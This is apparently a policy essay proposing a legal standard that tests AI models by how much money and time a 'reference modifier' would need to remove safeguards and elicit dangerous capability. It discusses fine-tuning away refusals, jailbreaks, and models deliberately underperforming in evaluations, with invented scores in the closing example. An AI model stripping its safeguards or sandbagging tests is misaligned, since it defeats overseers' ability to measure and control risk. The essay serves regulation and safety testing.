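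A fixed list of modifications would soon be out of date. Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list merging two models, deleting some of the weights and storing the weights less precisely, all of which can weaken safeguards. They add that testing every variant would take too much computing, and that nobody yet knows which ones testers could safely skip. The standard could therefore publish a minimum set of modifications to try, so that developers know what they have to test, and still count any other modification once someone shows that it produces the dangerous capability. The minimum might be removing refusals, fine-tuning on the dangerous subject, supplying documents, adding tools, and allowing long runs with many attempts.

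The threshold has to be a number. When Stelling and colleagues graded companies' frameworks, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Trials with people could help a regulator choose the number. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as those limited to web search. Repeating the trial with models of different strengths would show roughly which test score corresponds to a large gain in accuracy.

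The baseline is better left out of the score, because otherwise a rival's release could change whether the standard covers a model. The regulator would consider the baseline later, when deciding what to require of a covered model.

### The reference modifier

California's pistol law names common household tools to avoid arguments about what an owner might use. An AI standard needs a similar description of the person modifying the model, who could be called the *reference modifier*.

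Data protection law already has a test of this kind. An organisation that removes names from its records before publishing them must judge whether someone could still work out who the records describe. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, suggests imagining a "motivated intruder" and ignoring purely hypothetical risks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, organisations should consider the cost and time of identifying someone, the technology available and how it might change. They should take a method more seriously as it becomes cheaper. The guidance sets no budget, though, so it is still somewhat vague, as "easily" is.

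In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. One of his examples is a lone microbiology researcher with a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. Another is a five-person criminal group that is good with AI and has at least $50,000, but knows little about its target and wants results within a week. The researcher mainly needs help with planning, while the group needs knowledge. A company might call both "moderately capable", but a test designed for one could miss the danger from the other.

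Zhang also collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 companies' safety policies. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described none. Only Magic, which builds coding models, gave amounts for both the attacker's time and money. The table compares Magic's attacker with others in recent work, including one that the research organisation RAND used to study the theft of model weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who is trying to misuse a hosted model.

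| Proposal | Imagined attacker | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, second of five levels | One person skilled in computer security | Up to $10,000 | A few weeks |
| Clymer and colleagues | Novice acting alone | Under $30,000 | More than two weeks |
| Magic | Talented computer science undergraduate | $1 million of computing | 3 months |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Skilled in AI, able to collect specialist data | Seven figures of computing | Not stated |
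| Tse and colleagues, highest of four levels | Expert group with its own data | Comparable to a developer's | Not stated |

The amounts differ more than a hundredfold, partly because the proposals have different purposes. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what their strongest attacker could extract from it. That seems too demanding, because a group with a developer's resources could build its own model. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming their attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

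Records of past attacks give some idea of realistic amounts. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. In American terrorism cases with usable dates, the middle half of plots took between 20 and about 95 days to plan. None of these attackers was modifying an AI model, so the figures are only a rough guide. They would support three budgets like these:

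| Budget | Money | Time | Skill | Data and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,000 | 1 week | Can follow public guides and run existing software | Public data, rented computing |
| Professional | $10,000 | 1 month | Working AI engineer | Also data that one person can collect |
| Funded group | $1 million | 3 months | Several engineers and a specialist in the dangerous field | Also data that the specialist can write or buy |

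The budget covers computing, data and services, while time and skill have separate limits. The data column matters because Wallace and colleagues noted that building some of their biology training sets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

Every model would be tested at all three budgets, but the results would have different implications for open-weight and hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. However, they could download a modified copy if a funded group published one. For an open release, the regulator should therefore give serious weight to the $1 million result, even though few attackers have that much to spend.

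### Three forms of rule

A legislature could give officials a list of factors to weigh, as firearms law does with its eight factors. It could instead set a fixed threshold, such as a score of 70 on a $10,000 budget, or combine a fixed threshold with a release step for models whose developers can prove that a safeguard is secure.

| Form of rule | Predictability | Cost of compliance | Room for evasion |
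|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed factors | Low, since the result depends on who does the weighing | Little compulsory testing, but experts and lawyers in each dispute | Hard to design around, easy to argue about |
| Bright line | High once the tests exist | A full test for any model that might be near the line | Developers can train for the tests or aim just below the line |
| Bright line with release step | High for coverage, lower for release | The same, plus evidence from developers who want release | The same, plus weak safeguards presented as strong ones |

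The bright-line test with a release step looks best. A test that weighs several factors would leave a developer unsure of the result before an irreversible release. A bright line alone would give the developer of a hosted model no reason to improve its safeguards.

A university can't spend $1 million to prove that a small model is harmless, so the regulator could start with a cheap screen. A model that stayed, say, 30 points below the threshold after the standard $1,000 modifications would need no further testing. To discourage developers from aiming just below the threshold, the regulator could keep some tests secret and change them regularly. It could also have a narrow power to cover a model that scores slightly below the threshold, provided that it publishes its reasons.

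### Dollars or a share of the training cost

The European Union compares the computing used to modify a model with the computing used to train the original. The absolute cost of the modification is a better measure for a test of danger, because an attacker needs enough money to make the modification regardless of what the original model cost.

Suppose one model cost $200 million to train and another cost $2 million, and a $10,000 modification to each would make them equally dangerous. A rule that counted modifications costing up to 0.1% of the original training cost would allow $200,000 for the first model and $2,000 for the second, so it would cover only the first.

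Ratios can also make a cheap modification look difficult. *Token Buncher* (2025) estimates that turning a base model into an assistant that follows instructions takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as many as the paper's harmful fine-tuning runs. That explains why an attacker would rather fine-tune a finished model. But at $3 to $4 an hour, even 2,560 GPU-hours cost about $8,000 to $10,000, so a modifier with the professional budget could probably afford either. Ratios are more useful for deciding who is responsible for a modified model, which is how the EU uses them.

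### Why a failed attempt proves so little

Let $c$ be the lowest cost of modifying a model to reach the threshold. If a team succeeds after spending $s$, $c$ is at most $s$. If the team fails, $c$ might be higher than $s$, or the team might have missed a cheaper method. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

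A method that fails repeatedly in testing may still work for an attacker. If it fails on 40 independent attempts, its chance of working on any one attempt could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The calculation also covers only the method the team tried.

A regulator can make failures more informative by requiring testers to record what they did. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed unit for tampering and measure it in training steps, tokens, computing or effort. The record should include all of these, along with working hours, the testers' skills and the source of their data. It should also include failed attempts. If a team makes 40 attempts at $50 each and one works, finding the method cost up to $2,000, but repeating it costs $50. The higher figure is a fair estimate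 until the method becomes public, when it should be replaced by the lower one.

Testers should also plot the score against spending. Suppose a model scores 34 after $100 of work, 46 after $1,000 and 58 after $10,000. It has missed a threshold of 70, but it gains 12 points with each tenfold increase in spending and would reach 70 at $100,000 if the trend held. A curve that levels off at 50 is more reassuring, though not conclusive. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, a plot of successes would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens. Counting the steps completed would have given an earlier warning.

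The testers need a reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of defeating safeguards, paying them large sums when they do so, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. The regulator could check the testers' methods by giving them a locked model with a known hidden ability, as in the password experiments.

A safety margin can allow for the uncertainty that remains. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the margin has to reflect gaps in earlier evaluations and the risk that safeguards will fail, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A regulator could set the margin in dollars, for example by requiring a model to withstand $20,000 of modification work to pass a $10,000 threshold.

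A developer might also not try very hard when testing its model. The standard should therefore presume that a model reaches the threshold at any budget the testers didn't use in full, or at which they skipped a required modification. The developer could overturn this presumption by running a proper test. Models that pass the cheap screen would be exempt.

A model might also underperform deliberately. To check for this, testers should fine-tune it on correct answers, as in the sandbagging experiments, and compare its scores on related subjects. If it scores 85 on general microbiology and 30 on questions about pathogens, the developer should have to explain the gap. Records showing that the developer filtered the training data would be a good explanation. Without them, the regulator should treat the low score as unreliable.

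### Evidence for a hosted model

For a hosted model, the release step requires proof that the safeguards hold. Clymer and colleagues developed one way to provide it using a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their argument is based on how long it takes to get around the safeguards.

Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number they obtain against the time they spend. Experts then estimate how likely a novice would be to cause serious harm after a given time with an unguarded model. The two estimates fit together as follows:

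$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests, $Q$ is the number a novice makes per day with an unguarded model, and $E(r)$ is the extra time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and asks for three a day, which takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. Many will have given up by then, and the experts estimate how many would persist.

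After release, the imagined developer keeps testing the safeguards by paying for reports of jailbreaks, and by buying jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. That price would be a useful direct measure of how easily people can defeat the safeguards, although buying jailbreaks also rewards people for finding more. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after someone released a jailbreak that worked on everything, so a month was enough time to respond.

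Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It considers only novices, works poorly where a few answers could do great harm, and doesn't suit open-weight models. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds 13 adequate against users with little capability, 6 against moderately capable users and 3 against the most capable. A developer who wants to release a model at the $1 million budget would therefore need much stronger evidence than this safety case provides.

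The standard could use a fixed budget to decide which models it covers, and a safety case to decide whether to exempt a hosted model from the stricter duties. A fixed budget is simpler for the first decision because nobody has to estimate how many attackers exist or how patient they are. A safety case is better for the second because it takes account of monitoring and repairs.

### Setting a date for the next test

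A passing result goes out of date as modifications get cheaper. If the cost halves every $H$ months, a modification that costs $c$ today will cost $c \times 2^{-t/H}$ after $t$ months. It comes within the budget $B$ when

$$t=H\log_2\frac{c}{B}$$

Suppose the cheapest successful modification costs $80,000, the budget is $10,000 and the cost halves every eight months. The cost has to halve three times to reach the budget, which takes 24 months. A model tested in January 2027 would therefore reach the threshold in January 2029.

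The retest should come sooner, because $80,000 is only the lowest cost the testers found. If the true cost might be half that, the calculation starts from $40,000 and gives 16 months, or May 2028.

The eight-month halving time comes from an estimate by Ho and colleagues, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), that better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 2.83 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5, which would shorten the 24 months to 20. Cheaper hardware reduces the cost further, and AI systems that do AI research could make methods improve faster, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

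None of these estimates measures the cost of modifying a finished model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the gain may come from training at larger scale, in which case small fine-tuning runs might get cheaper more slowly. But the cost of removing refusals from large Llama models fell from about $200 to $2.50, halving roughly every two months, which suggests that these runs could get cheaper faster. At that rate, the $80,000 modification would come within budget in six months. A regulator should estimate $H$ separately for each kind of modification and use the faster rate when in doubt.

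The cost of modifying a model can also drop suddenly, so some events should trigger an early retest. Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest after a material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. The regulator should add events outside the developer's control, such as the publication of a cheaper method or the release of a stronger model that people can use for distillation. If somebody publishes a modified copy that reaches the threshold, no retest is needed, because the cost of obtaining the capability has fallen to that of a download.

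Before an open-weight release, the regulator can use the formula in reverse, by choosing how long the dangerous ability should stay out of reach and calculating what the model must withstand today:

$$c\ge B\times 2^{t/H}$$

With a $10,000 budget and an eight-month halving time, modifying the model must initially cost at least $80,000 to give two years of protection. Five years requires about $1.8 million, more than the largest of the three budgets. Few open-weight models with dangerous knowledge could meet that, and the regulator might reasonably accept a shorter period if other models are likely to catch up anyway.

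### Three models at three budgets

Suppose three models have similar general abilities. The first is an open-weight model with refusal training. The second is also open-weight, but its developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. The third is a hosted model with classifiers, whose developer keeps the weights secure and doesn't offer fine-tuning. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 70.

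| Test | Open, refusal training | Open, filtered data | Hosted, classifiers | At or above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 2 | 24 | 3 | None |
| $1,000 | 82 | 41 | 9 | Refusal-trained |
| $10,000 | 85 | 61 | 28 | Refusal-trained |
| $1 million | 89 | 83 | 74 | All three |
| $10,000, two years later | 90 | 70 | 15 | Refusal-trained, filtered |

A regulator who tested only the released versions would think the filtered model was the most dangerous, because it tries to answer and sometimes guesses correctly. After $1,000 of modification work, the refusal-trained model scores far higher. A regulator who tested the modified versions would therefore disregard its refusals and would normally oppose its publication. If attackers could already download a model that scored 85 after the same work, blocking the refusal-trained model would achieve little. The regulator might then allow publication,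 but would have to record how much the capability available to attackers had risen since a fixed date.

The filtered model is the hardest case. It passes at $10,000, and the testers first brought it to 70 after spending $80,000, so on the eight-month assumption it would reach 70 at $10,000 in exactly two years. That leaves no margin for a cheaper method that the testers missed, so a cautious regulator would start by giving access only to approved researchers. The result also depends on the list of modifications. If testers could not give the model documents to read, it might score only 66 at $1 million, and the standard would never cover it.

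The hosted model also passes at $10,000, but a funded group can find a jailbreak that exposes most of its ability. It could stay open to the public if the developer kept testing the safeguards, reported the results and repaired serious faults within a month. Two years later, its score at $10,000 has fallen from 28 to 15 because the developer has improved the classifiers. Both open-weight models have become easier to misuse over the same period. If a thief published the hosted model's weights, the model would probably score about as high as the refusal-trained model at $1,000, and it would have to lose its exemption from the stricter duties.
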